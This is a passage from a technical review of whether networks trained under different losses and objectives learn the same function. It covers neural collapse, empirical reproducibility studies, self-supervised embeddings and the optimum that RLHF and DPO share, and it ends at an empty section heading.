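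$$\cos\theta=-\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

The class vectors point in opposite directions for two classes, are 120° apart for three, and are about 96.4° apart for ten (a cosine of $-1/9$). This arrangement is called a simplex, and it has the largest angle that every pair can share.

In a fully collapsed network with equal biases, every training example gets a score of $s$ for its own class and $-s/(K-1)$ for each of the others, apart from a constant added to all the scores. Only the scale $s$ can depend on the loss. If a linearised network started from the zero function, two losses whose fitted outputs matched in this way would give the same predicted class for every input. But networks in the kernel regime generally can't collapse, because their features hardly change during training. Collapse therefore makes the fitted outputs match in networks where the rest of the five-premise argument fails.

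### Why several losses have the same optimal features

*Are All Losses Created Equal* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2022) proves that this geometry is optimal for a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal loss. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct class, so examples the network already classifies well count for less.

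Their proof uses the free-features model, also called the unconstrained features model. It drops all the layers before the last one and treats the features $h_{k,i}$ of example $i$ in class $k$ as numbers that the optimiser can choose directly:

$$\min_{W,H,b}\;\frac1N\sum_{k,i}\ell(Wh_{k,i}+b,\,k)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|^2,$$

where $H$ contains all the features. The justification is that a very large network can produce almost any features on a finite training set. The inputs do not appear in the problem at all.

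The argument has three steps:

1. Let $t=\sum_{j\ne k}(z_j-z_k)$ be the total of the wrong classes' scores relative to the correct one. For a given $t$, the loss is lowest when all the wrong classes have equal scores. For cross-entropy, this follows from the convexity of the exponential function, and the lowest loss is $\phi(t)=\log\!\big(1+(K-1)e^{t/(K-1)}\big)$.
2. Producing a score gap requires large weights or large features. The cheapest way to give every example the same gap is a simplex in which the features are proportional to the matching rows of $W$. Its cost is proportional to $|t|$.
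3. The sum $\phi(t)+c|t|$, where $c$ depends on the penalties, has only one minimum, so every example ends with the same gap.

The theorem requires classes of equal size and more features than classes. For convex losses such as cross-entropy and label smoothing, Zhou and colleagues also show that the free-features problem has no false minima. Wherever the gradient is zero, either the solution is optimal or the loss curves downwards in some direction. They prove this only locally for focal loss, which is convex in only part of the space.

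Squared loss does not have the form required in the first step, but separate work reached a similar result for it. Without a bias term, the optimal class means are at right angles instead of forming a simplex. This difference adds the same constant to every class's score on the training examples, so the predicted classes do not change.

The losses share a geometry but lead to different levels of confidence. Setting the derivative of $\phi(t)+c|t|$ to zero shows that cross-entropy gives each wrong class a probability of $c$. Label smoothing, which spreads a share $\alpha$ of the label evenly over all $K$ classes, gives each wrong class $c+\alpha/K$. With ten classes, $\alpha=0.1$ and $c=0.001$, the correct class gets a probability of 0.991 under cross-entropy, and its score exceeds each of the others by 6.9. Under label smoothing, its probability is 0.901 and the gap is 4.4.

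### Accuracy in small and large networks

To test the theory, Zhou and colleagues trained WideResNet-50-2, a residual network twice the standard width, on CIFAR-10 for 800 passes through the data. Training accuracy reached 100% and the measures of collapse fell to small values with all four losses (cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss and squared loss).

They then varied the width from a quarter of the standard to twice the standard, along with the length of training. With the narrowest network and 100 passes, the largest difference in test accuracy between any two losses was 1.04 percentage points. With the widest network and 800 passes, it was 0.36 points. The features of the small, briefly trained networks varied about a thousand times as much within classes, relative to the variation between classes. The losses also drew closer on miniImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

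| Test accuracy on miniImageNet | Quarter width, 100 passes | Double width, 800 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.95% | 79.30% |
| Squared loss | 69.15% | 79.62% |
| Focal loss | 70.20% | 79.32% |
| Label smoothing | 70.40% | 80.20% |

The gap between the best and worst loss fell by about two thirds, while the average error rate fell by about a third, so higher accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the convergence. But the two columns differ in both width and training time, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of collapse.

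Zhou and colleagues conclude that when one loss does better than another, it is probably because training stopped short of the optimum. This is a plausible explanation for differences in accuracy, but the two large miniImageNet networks trained with cross-entropy and label smoothing could still disagree on 0.9% to 40.5% of test images.

### What collapse leaves open

Two networks can collapse perfectly on the same training data and still disagree elsewhere. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, and the training inputs are whole numbers labeled even or odd. One network has the single feature $\cos(\pi x)$, and the other has $\cos(3\pi x)$. Both features equal 1 at every even number and −1 at every odd number, so the networks have the same class means and can use the same last layer. But at $x=\tfrac13$, the first feature is 0.5 and the second is −1, so the networks predict different classes.

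Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) point out in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that a model can collapse completely on its training data and still be a random function on new inputs. They define two kinds of collapse on test data. In strong test collapse, the features of a new input converge to the mean of the correct class. They consider this unrealistic because it would have to happen at every training-set size, so even a network trained on ten images would contain a perfect classifier. In weak test collapse, the features need only converge to one of the class means, possibly a wrong one.

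Neither occurred in their experiments. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its features collapsed on the training images but not on the test images. Larger training sets made the test features more concentrated and the training features less concentrated.

Papyan and colleagues observed that test accuracy and resistance to adversarial examples improved as the networks collapsed, and suggested that the geometry caused both improvements. A review, *Neural Collapse* (2022), mentions a generalisation bound that favours networks with collapsed training features, but concludes that collapse on test data depends too much on the dataset to explain generalisation. According to *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023), the theories of why collapse occurs describe only optimisation on the training set.

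Collapse is not necessary for good performance either. Hui and colleagues point out that networks trained for less than one pass over a very large dataset never fit their training set, so they do not collapse. But they can perform as well as networks that collapse.

### Representations and transfer

When networks are trained to perform well in practice, training often stops before they collapse, and the loss then has a large effect on their last layers. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine objectives, using eight seeds for each. They measured class separation as one minus the ratio of the average distance within classes to the average distance overall, so full collapse gives 1. They also tested how useful the features were for recognising 196 models of car, both by training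 a new linear classifier on the frozen features and by retraining the whole network.

| Objective | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, frozen features | Cars, whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared loss | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

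Cross-entropy and squared loss led to almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but accuracy on cars using their frozen features differed by 45 points. A likely reason is that nearly collapsed features have lost the differences between images of the same class, which a new task may depend on. Experiments with cosine softmax support this explanation. This form of cross-entropy computes each score from the angle between the features and the class's weights, divided by a constant called the temperature. When Kornblith and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 77.6%, while class separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%.

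Kornblith and colleagues compared layers using centred kernel alignment, a measure of representational similarity. They found that the earlier layers were similar under all nine objectives and that consistent differences appeared only in about the last third of the network. The choice of loss hardly mattered when the whole network was retrained, perhaps because retraining changes these late layers substantially.

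Kornblith and colleagues also took the images that two networks both misclassified and counted how often the networks gave the same wrong answer. On this measure, the networks clustered mostly by objective, and networks trained with squared loss were unlike all the others. So the loss affects the function beyond the effect of the seed. The seed matters too, since even the two most similar networks disagreed on 13.9% of all validation images.

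Kornblith and colleagues took a majority vote over the eight networks trained with each objective. The votes for cross-entropy and squared loss, the least similar pair, still differed on 11.5% of images. Some of that difference is probably chance, because the majority vote of eight networks also varies with their random seeds.

The losses led to different confidence as well. Label smoothing reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 7.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

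These results do not contradict those of Zhou and colleagues, because Kornblith and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on held-out images was highest. At that point, the networks classified only 92% to 94% of their training images correctly. Training until collapse might have made the functions more similar, but neither group compared the individual predictions of fully collapsed networks.

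### Proofs that include the inputs

Critics of the free-features model object that penalizing the features is not the same as penalizing the weights that produce them, because some features are much harder than others to compute from the actual inputs. Two newer proofs deal with the whole network.

*Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) studies gradient descent on squared loss. The networks have at least as many neurons in the first layer as there are training examples, and end in two or more linear layers. Training first fits the data closely. Weight decay then balances the linear layers, so that $W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1}\approx W_\ell W_\ell^\top$ for consecutive weight matrices. The last hidden features then have almost no component that the output layer ignores. Since all examples of a class have nearly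 the same output, they also have nearly the same features.

Showing that the class means become perpendicular requires further conditions. The network must have many linear layers, and the solution must be close to a global optimum or remain stable at a large learning rate. If the linear layers together stretch some directions 16 times as much as others, the ratio in each layer is 2 with four balanced layers and about 1.4 with eight. Adding layers brings this ratio closer to 1, and the angles between the class means approach 90 degrees.

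Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* that, for both cross-entropy and squared loss, the best solutions for residual networks and transformers come closer to collapse as the number of blocks $L$ grows, with a distance of order $1/\sqrt L$ up to logarithmic factors. This happens because a deep residual network can move features with little weight-decay penalty. To multiply a number by $e^a$, for example, each block can multiply it by about $1+a/L$. The sum of the squared weights is then $L\,(a/L)^2=a^2/L$, which vanishes as $L$ grows. Weight decay therefore stops favouring features that are easy to compute, and the free-features model becomes accurate.

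This result holds for blocks with one linear layer. With two linear layers per block, as in standard transformers, the penalty on the earlier layers must shrink as depth increases, or some datasets will not lead to collapse. The theorem also covers only the best possible solution, which training may not find. In experiments with 2 to 34 blocks, however, gradient descent generally produced tighter collapse in deeper networks.

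The collapse result does not cover language-model pretraining, because the same text can have several continuations and so no single correct label.

Neither proof determines what happens on test inputs. The construction by Súkeník and colleagues moves the training examples one at a time along separate paths, and the objective does not depend on where other inputs go. The theorem for residual networks requires only equally large classes and no repeated training inputs, so it would hold even if the labels were random and there were nothing to learn about new inputs.

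## How similar differently trained networks are in practice

Ordinary networks learn features, train for a limited time and rarely use squared loss, so the theory does not determine how similar their functions are. Direct comparisons show that networks with the same training data usually share many of their errors. Several also show differences that a change of seed cannot explain. Most of these experiments vary the architecture, the seed or the data, and only a few change the objective alone.

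### Evidence for similar functions

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations. They combined fully connected, convolutional, residual and transformer networks with three optimisers, several batch sizes and learning rates, weight decay or none, two kinds of data augmentation and ten seeds. They saved each network about 70 times during training and measured the distance between two sets of class probabilities $p$ and $q$ on $N$ images as

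$$d(p,q)=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_c\sqrt{p_n(c)\,q_n(c)}.$$

The distance is zero when the probabilities are identical. With two classes, it is about 0.11 if one network gives the first class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5.

A network's predictions on the 50,000 training images form a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. Mao and colleagues found that three coordinates reproduced 76% of the pattern of distances between these points, and 50 coordinates reproduced 98%. On test images, the figures were 63% and 95%. Most networks therefore went through similar predictions as they trained. Architecture affected the path of these predictions most, followed by the optimiser and batch size, while weight decay and augmentation usually made little difference. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon followed a path similar to the others.

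Networks on the same low-dimensional surface can still be far apart. On test images, the median error was 39.7% for fully connected networks and 9.6% for large residual networks, so two networks with these error rates must disagree on at least 30% of the images. Part of the shared structure arises because every successful run starts near uniform guessing and ends near the correct training labels. All the networks were trained with cross-entropy, so the experiment does not show how a different loss would affect the results.

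*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) reports much closer agreement among 50 small transformers that were trained on a number theory task and differed only in their random seed. Each received 128 numbers describing an elliptic curve, a type of cubic equation, and had to predict whether the curve's rank was 0 or 1. The rank measures how large the curve's set of rational solutions is. On average, two networks agreed on 99.2% of the test curves, and every pair agreed on more than 98.8%.

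Konda concludes that the networks all compute effectively the same function, but their high accuracy alone guaranteed most of their agreement. The networks were about 99.1% accurate, so two of them would agree on about 98.2% of curves even if they shared no errors. The observed agreement means they shared slightly more than half of their errors (an error consistency of about 0.55). Their internal workings are further evidence of a common solution. In all 50 networks, attention concentrated on the inputs at prime-numbered positions, which determine the rest. In a representative network, one neuron's input weights closely matched those in a known formula for estimating the rank.

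Networks trained under different objectives can also learn similar functions. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) compares seven diffusion models, which turn random noise into images. All seven were trained on CIFAR-10, and they produced very similar images from the same noise despite different architectures and training methods. One method, consistency training, uses a different loss from standard diffusion training. The outputs are probably similar because the data and the noise process largely determine one ideal map from noise to images, so the different losses have nearly the same target. By contrast, class labels determine much less about a classifier's outputs away from the training images.

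### Width and decision regions

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared classifiers on blends of images as well as on the images themselves. They drew a plane through three CIFAR-10 images and recorded each network's predicted class at 2,500 points on it. Their reproducibility score is the share of points where two networks agree, averaged over 500 planes. For networks trained with SGD, the scores between seeds were:

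| Network | Agreement between seeds | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (residual) | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG (convolutional) | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

Two ResNet-18 networks, each with 95.3% accuracy, can disagree on at most 9.4% of test images, but they disagreed on 16.3% of the points in these planes. The networks therefore agree less in the space between ordinary images than on the images themselves. Accuracy does not fully determine reproducibility, since the vision transformer was more reproducible than the more accurate MLP-Mixer.

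Wider convolutional networks tended to agree more, and the widest network in the comparison had the highest score. To isolate the effect of width, Somepalli and colleagues varied the number of channels in ResNet-18 and gave 20% of the training images wrong labels. Narrow and wide networks were both highly reproducible, but agreement fell sharply at the width where the network could only just fit most of the training data. At that width, the class regions broke into many small fragments that changed from seed to seed. The drop was smaller with clean labels. Kernel theory explains only part of the rise in agreement at greater widths, because the random initial function remains at any width.

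The hidden layers of large networks can be less reproducible than their outputs. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) found in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* that when a residual network is very large for its training set, many consecutive layers have nearly the same representation, and a single direction accounts for most of the variation in that representation. The shared representation differed greatly between seeds, while layers other than those layers were fairly similar across seeds and architectures.

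### Equal accuracy, different errors

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the predictions of wide and deep networks. On CIFAR-10, they trained 100 networks with 62 layers and 100 networks with 14 layers and double the width. The average accuracies of the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. For each test image, they calculated the share of each group that classified it correctly. These shares differed substantially more between the wide and deep groups than between two separate groups of 100 deep networks. Averaging over many seeds removes most of the random variation, so this is good evidence that architecture changes the function a network typically learns.

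The differences on ImageNet were systematic but small. Accuracy differed significantly on 419 of the 1,000 classes, compared with about 50 expected by chance. The wide networks were more accurate on buildings and geological formations (74.9% against 74.6%), and the deep ones on consumer goods (72.4% against 72.1%). On 118 breeds and types of dog, both groups scored 81.6%.

Larger changes to the training method produce larger differences between networks. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 models with a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Most comparisons used only models with 74% to 78% accuracy. For each pair, they measured the share of images that exactly one of the two models classified correctly. This share was smallest when only the seed changed. It was larger when settings such as the learning rate changed, larger still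 for changes in architecture, then objective, and largest for changes in the training dataset.

Combining models confirmed that their errors differed. ResNet-50 had 76.5% accuracy, and ALIGN, which was trained on images paired with text, had 75.5%. Together they reached 83.4%, which was possible only because they often failed on different images. CLIP, also trained on images and text, did better than ResNet-50 on man-made objects and worse on nature.

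This is strong evidence that equally accurate models can learn different functions, but weaker evidence about the effect of the training objective. Only two of the 82 models were trained on ImageNet with a different objective. CLIP and ALIGN differed in both objective and data, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that CLIP's strengths come from its data.

Training order can also leave lasting differences between networks. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST from identical initial weights. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other did the reverse. Both then trained on the same sequence of batches containing all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy, within 0.2 percentage points of each other. At that stage, the two networks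 still disagreed on an average of 3.06% of test images. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the disagreement was 2.93% after 50,000 updates, or about 128 passes through the data.

After 10,000 updates in the main experiment, the paired networks had average error rates of 1.40% and 1.52%, so their average disagreement could not exceed about 2.9%. It was 2.74%, close to that maximum, so the networks shared few errors. But Mutlu did not compare networks that differed only in their seed, so task order may matter no more than an ordinary change of seed.

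By the five-premise argument, the training order would have no lasting effect on a linearised network under squared loss, provided the last phase included every earlier example and trained to zero error. Part of the lasting effect in Mutlu's networks may come from ReLU neurons that get stuck at zero. In five pairs of networks, replacing ReLU with a version that keeps a small slope for negative values cut the final disagreement from 2.56% to 1.44%.

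### Supervised and self-supervised training

Self-supervised training derives its targets from the data instead of from human labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs to two altered versions of the same image and dissimilar outputs to different images. Masked image modelling trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image. Self-distillation trains a network to match the outputs of a second network, whose weights are a moving average of the first network's weights.

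A network trained with a contrastive loss usually outputs an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers with no fixed meaning. A typical contrastive loss depends only on the angles between embeddings, so rotating all of them together leaves the loss unchanged. Two networks can therefore have the same loss and the same angles between embeddings, yet give different numbers for every image. Comparing their outputs with a classifier's is even less direct, because a classifier outputs class scores. Instead of comparing outputs directly, researchers fit a linear map between two sets of embeddings, train a linear classifier on each, or check whether the same images lie close together in both.

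The theory of linearised networks does not require labels. If the objective depends on the weights only through the outputs on the training inputs (including the altered images), the initial function and the final outputs on those inputs determine the output on every other input. But self-supervised objectives often have many minima, and the initial function can determine which one training reaches.

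The running example with two training inputs can illustrate this. Suppose the objective is $(z_1z_2+1)^2$, which, like a contrastive loss, depends only on the product of the two outputs. It is smallest whenever $z_1z_2=-1$:

| Final outputs on the training inputs | Interpolator's output at $x$ |
|---|---|
| $(1,-1)$ | 0.40 |
| $(-1,1)$ | −0.40 |
| $(2,-0.5)$ | 1.20 |

Under gradient flow, initial outputs of $(0.1,-0.1)$ lead to the first solution, and $(-0.1,0.1)$ to the second. If both outputs start at zero, the gradient is zero and the network does not train. Setting the initial function to zero, which makes very wide networks agree under squared loss, therefore does not work here.

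A linear classifier trained on the output can undo a change of sign, so the first two solutions are equally useful. But a linear classifier cannot generally make a self-supervised network equivalent to a supervised one. Contrastive learning separates two images of the same class, while supervised training gives them the same target. The two networks' final outputs on the training data therefore differ, and kernel theory gives no reason to expect their functions to match.

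Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, tested how the objective affects embeddings. They trained transformers on the same 121,135 chest radiographs, from the same pretrained weights and for the same number of steps, with five objectives and three seeds for each. For 2,500 new radiographs, they then measured what share of an image's ten nearest neighbours two models had in common. Random sets of neighbours would share 0.4%. They also repeated three of the objectives with more radiographs and a different training recipe. For the smaller of two model sizes, pairs that differed only in their seed shared:

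| Objective | Main experiment | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for 13 medical findings | 6.2% | 10.0% |
| Masked image modelling | 41.1% | – |
| Self-distillation | 57.1% | – |
| Contrastive, two versions of an image | 60.6% | 80.2% |
| Contrastive, image and written report | 65.3% | 66.8% |

Models trained with different objectives shared only 9.1% of neighbours on average. The low overlap of label-trained models does not account for this, because the other pairs of objectives would average at most about 15% even if label-trained models shared no neighbours with the rest. For the four objectives other than labels, changing the objective therefore altered the embeddings far more than changing the seed. On tissue images, training on labels again gave the least reproducible embeddings in the smaller models, but the difference was not clear in the larger ones.

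Two label-trained models with low overlap may still have made the same diagnoses. Labels don't determine how to arrange radiographs with the same findings, which may be why different seeds arranged them differently. Accuracy was also largely unrelated to agreement. One measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks an image with a finding above one without it. Averaged over 14 findings, the AUROC was 0.797 for label-trained models and 0.734 for the much more reproducible models trained on two versions of an image.

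Models with different neighbours can still contain much the same diagnostic information. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared 18 public medical models and found that pairs shared only 9.1% of neighbours on chest radiographs. They fitted a linear map between each pair using 4,096 unlabelled radiographs. With this map, a classifier built for one model worked on the other and kept 98.7% of its AUROC on average. Without it, classifiers moved between models of equal width performed at chance (AUROC 0.506). AUROC measures overall performance, so a transferred classifier could still give different answers for individual patients.

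### Do representations converge with scale?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations approach a shared statistical model of the world, even when their objectives, data and types of input differ. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, lists three proposed reasons: training may favour simple solutions; larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to have a good solution in common; and few representations may suit many tasks at once.

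Cifuentes also offers some theoretical support, using mathematical systems that predict how an environment responds to actions. If two linear systems of the smallest possible size make nearly the same predictions, then under certain conditions they have nearly the same structure. The result does not hold for a more general class of systems. To apply it to neural networks, one would have to show that they contain such minimal linear systems.

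The evidence for the hypothesis became weaker when *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that widely used similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. For two random representations with $d$ neurons each, measured on $n$ images, the standard form of centred kernel alignment is about $d/(n+d)$, which is about 0.5 for 1,000 neurons and 1,000 images. Depth inflates the scores too, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs.

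Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the images for one network, recalculating the score each time, and counting only similarity above what shuffling produces. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures that compare the overall arrangement of the data, but remained for measures that compare nearest neighbours. Networks increasingly agreed on which items were close together, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that these measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is not simply between local and global structure.

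The medical models give little evidence that networks converge as they get larger. On chest radiographs, larger models agreed more with the others (rank correlation 0.58), but this relationship was no longer significant after Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues adjusted for embedding width. Models of radiographs and models of the accompanying reports shared only about 1.3% of neighbours. Stronger convergence would still be only indirect evidence that the models' predictive functions match.

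### Isolating the effect of the objective

Two networks need similar accuracy before comparing their predictions can show much about the effect of the objective. Somepalli and colleagues' ResNet-18 and vision transformer have accuracies of 95.3% and 75.5%, so they must disagree on at least 19.8% of test images, although the paper remarks that they make similar predictions on test data. Width also matters because it changes how much networks trained from different random seeds disagree. Near the width where a network can only just fit its training data, this random variation could hide an effect of the objective.

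Networks may also agree because they share training data. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested this by training contrastive models on two separate sets of patients. Models with the same seed but different patients shared 78.0% of neighbours, while models with the same patients but different seeds shared 59.4%. The similarity here did not depend on training on the same images. However, both sets came from the same collection of radiographs, so the test does not show what happens when the data come from different sources.

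Easy test inputs can raise agreement too. In Konda's study, 60.4% of the test curves had exactly the same input numbers as a training curve. A representative network was 99.7% accurate on those curves and 98.9% accurate on the others, so about 70% of its errors fell on the remaining 40%. At the other extreme, Somepalli and colleagues tested networks on images made of random pixels. One convolutional network classified them all as birds, while the vision transformer classified them as frogs or cars. Training on photographs evidently did little to make the networks agree on such images.

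Several of the most detailed comparisons, including Mao and colleagues' training paths, Konda's transformers and Mutlu's pairs, keep the same loss throughout, so they cannot isolate the effect of the objective. Somepalli and colleagues varied the objective in two smaller experiments. One used mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. ResNet-18 networks trained with and without mixup agreed on 77.4% of points, below the seed baseline of 83.7%. For the vision transformer, agreement was 80.8%, above its baseline of 75.1%. The baseline runs therefore probably differed in some other way, which makes both comparisons hard to interpret.

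Their other experiment, on distillation, gives clearer evidence. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's outputs instead of the original labels. Somepalli and colleagues compared each student with a network that had the same architecture and initial weights but was trained in the standard way. In almost every combination, the student's decision regions were closer to the teacher's than the standard network's were. Changing the objective therefore changed the function, as the theory predicts when two objectives have different targets.

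For losses that use the same labels, the most direct evidence is still Kornblith and colleagues' comparison of nine objectives on ImageNet, although they stopped training early. The closest test of the infinite-width theory would compare individual predictions under several losses as width increases, with each network trained until it fits the data. None of these experiments does this.

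## Fine-tuning language models under different objectives

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ gives $\pi(y|x)$, the probability that the model answers the prompt $x$ with $y$. Developers first train the model to predict huge amounts of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower task. They often choose between different objectives for fine-tuning the same pretrained model, so fine-tuning is a practical test of how much the objective matters.

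### Three objectives

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses by minimising cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\log\pi(y|x).$$

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons instead. People see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. A reward difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), which samples responses from the language model and makes high-reward ones more likely. The objective is

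$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The penalty keeps the model close to a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model after SFT.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Let $\delta_\pi=\log\pi(y_w|x)-\log\pi(y_l|x)$ measure how strongly a model favours the preferred response. The loss is

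$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb E\log\sigma\big(\beta(\delta_\pi-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big).$$

### The shared optimum of RLHF and DPO

For a single prompt, one can rewrite the RLHF objective as

$$-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)+\beta\log Z,\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The KL term vanishes only at $\pi=\pi^*$, so the best possible model is the reference model reweighted by the exponentiated reward.

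Taking logarithms and comparing two responses cancels $Z$:

$$r(y_w)-r(y_l)=\beta(\delta_{\pi^*}-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability in the DPO loss. With unlimited comparisons that link all the responses, the loss is lowest at $\pi^*$, where the predicted preferences match the true ones.

For example, suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 0.2 and response B a probability of 0.8, and A's reward is 1 higher than B's. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimum gives A a probability of 0.65. With $\beta=1$, it gives A a probability of only 0.40.

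This equivalence does not depend on width, and would hold even for a lookup table with one adjustable number per response. It assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that there are unlimited comparisons, and that training can find the best of all possible policies (a policy is a rule for assigning probabilities to responses). Many policies can fit a finite dataset, and the derivation of DPO does not determine which one training will find. The five-premise argument for linearised networks does apply to finite data, and it predicts outputs on new inputs.

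### When the equivalence fails

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods optimise the same objective if and only if every comparison in the data satisfies

$$\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}>-\frac{r(y_w)-r(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

This means the RLHF optimum must favour the response people prefer. The example with $\beta=1$ violates the condition, because $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}=\log 0.25\approx-1.39$ is below $-1$. In such cases, they say, DPO improves the model only relative to the reference. The DPO loss can fall while the model still favours the worse response.

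The "only if" is too strong under ideal conditions. In the example, with unlimited comparisons, 73% would favour A, and the DPO loss would be lowest at $\delta_\pi-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}=1$. That gives A a probability of 0.40, as RLHF does. The two methods therefore share an optimum whether or not the condition holds, and the condition determines only whether that optimum agrees with people's preferences.

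Limited data cause a more serious problem. If the dataset contains the pair only once, with A preferred, no finite value of $\delta_\pi$ minimizes the DPO loss, so training keeps increasing it, much as happens with cross-entropy on hard labels. The loss constrains only the ratio of the two probabilities, so both can shrink. Yang and colleagues cite work by Fisch and others in which even preferred responses ended up with probabilities near zero. RLHF avoids this as long as the reward model's scores stay finite, because its penalty covers every response the model might give.

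Yang and colleagues propose a modified loss that requires a larger margin in favour of the preferred response. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion weights, on the same comparisons with this loss and with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of real user queries, the win rate was 32.6% with the modified loss and 28.9% with DPO, and the 90% confidence intervals narrowly avoid overlapping.

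### Online and offline training

DPO learns offline from a fixed set of responses, while RLHF learns online from new responses that the model generates during training. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) proves that the two approaches can give the same policy even with limited data. The theorem assumes exact optimisation and a reward model that can express the same functions as the policy. Any policy defines a reward, which is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to a response's tokens. If the reward model can express these rewards and no others, fitting it by maximum likelihood and then finding its best policy gives the same result as fitting the policy directly. With a reference model, the theorem also requires that the policy can represent the optimum.

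Generating more responses does not add information about human preferences either, since the reward model that scores them learned from the original comparisons.

Swamy and colleagues tested this by training Pythia models, a family of open language models, to write summaries. They used the DPO loss for both approaches, and the policy and reward model started from the same weights and learned from the same comparisons. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and training continued on the best and worst. Online training consistently produced better summaries, as judged by GPT-4o. The gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the amount of preference data.

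They then tested several explanations for the gap. A second pass over the offline data did not close it. If extra samples made optimisation easier, adding more prompts should have helped online training, but nearly tripling them barely improved it. Online training also kept its advantage when all the comparisons came from a single model's responses. Ordinary reward models predicted held-out human preferences better than rewards built from token probabilities did, which was one clue to the cause.

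Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks can often learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the reward model learns a simple judge. Online training then only has to search policies that are optimal for simple judges, while offline training searches all policies.

If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, which are easy to write, online training improved the win rate by only about one point. It also gave no improvement when the reward was word overlap with a human-written summary, which a judge can't calculate without knowing that summary. Swamy and colleagues present this explanation as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The experiments cover one kind of task, but they show that two procedures with the same theoretical optimum can produce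 measurably different functions.

### Is fine-tuning in the kernel regime?

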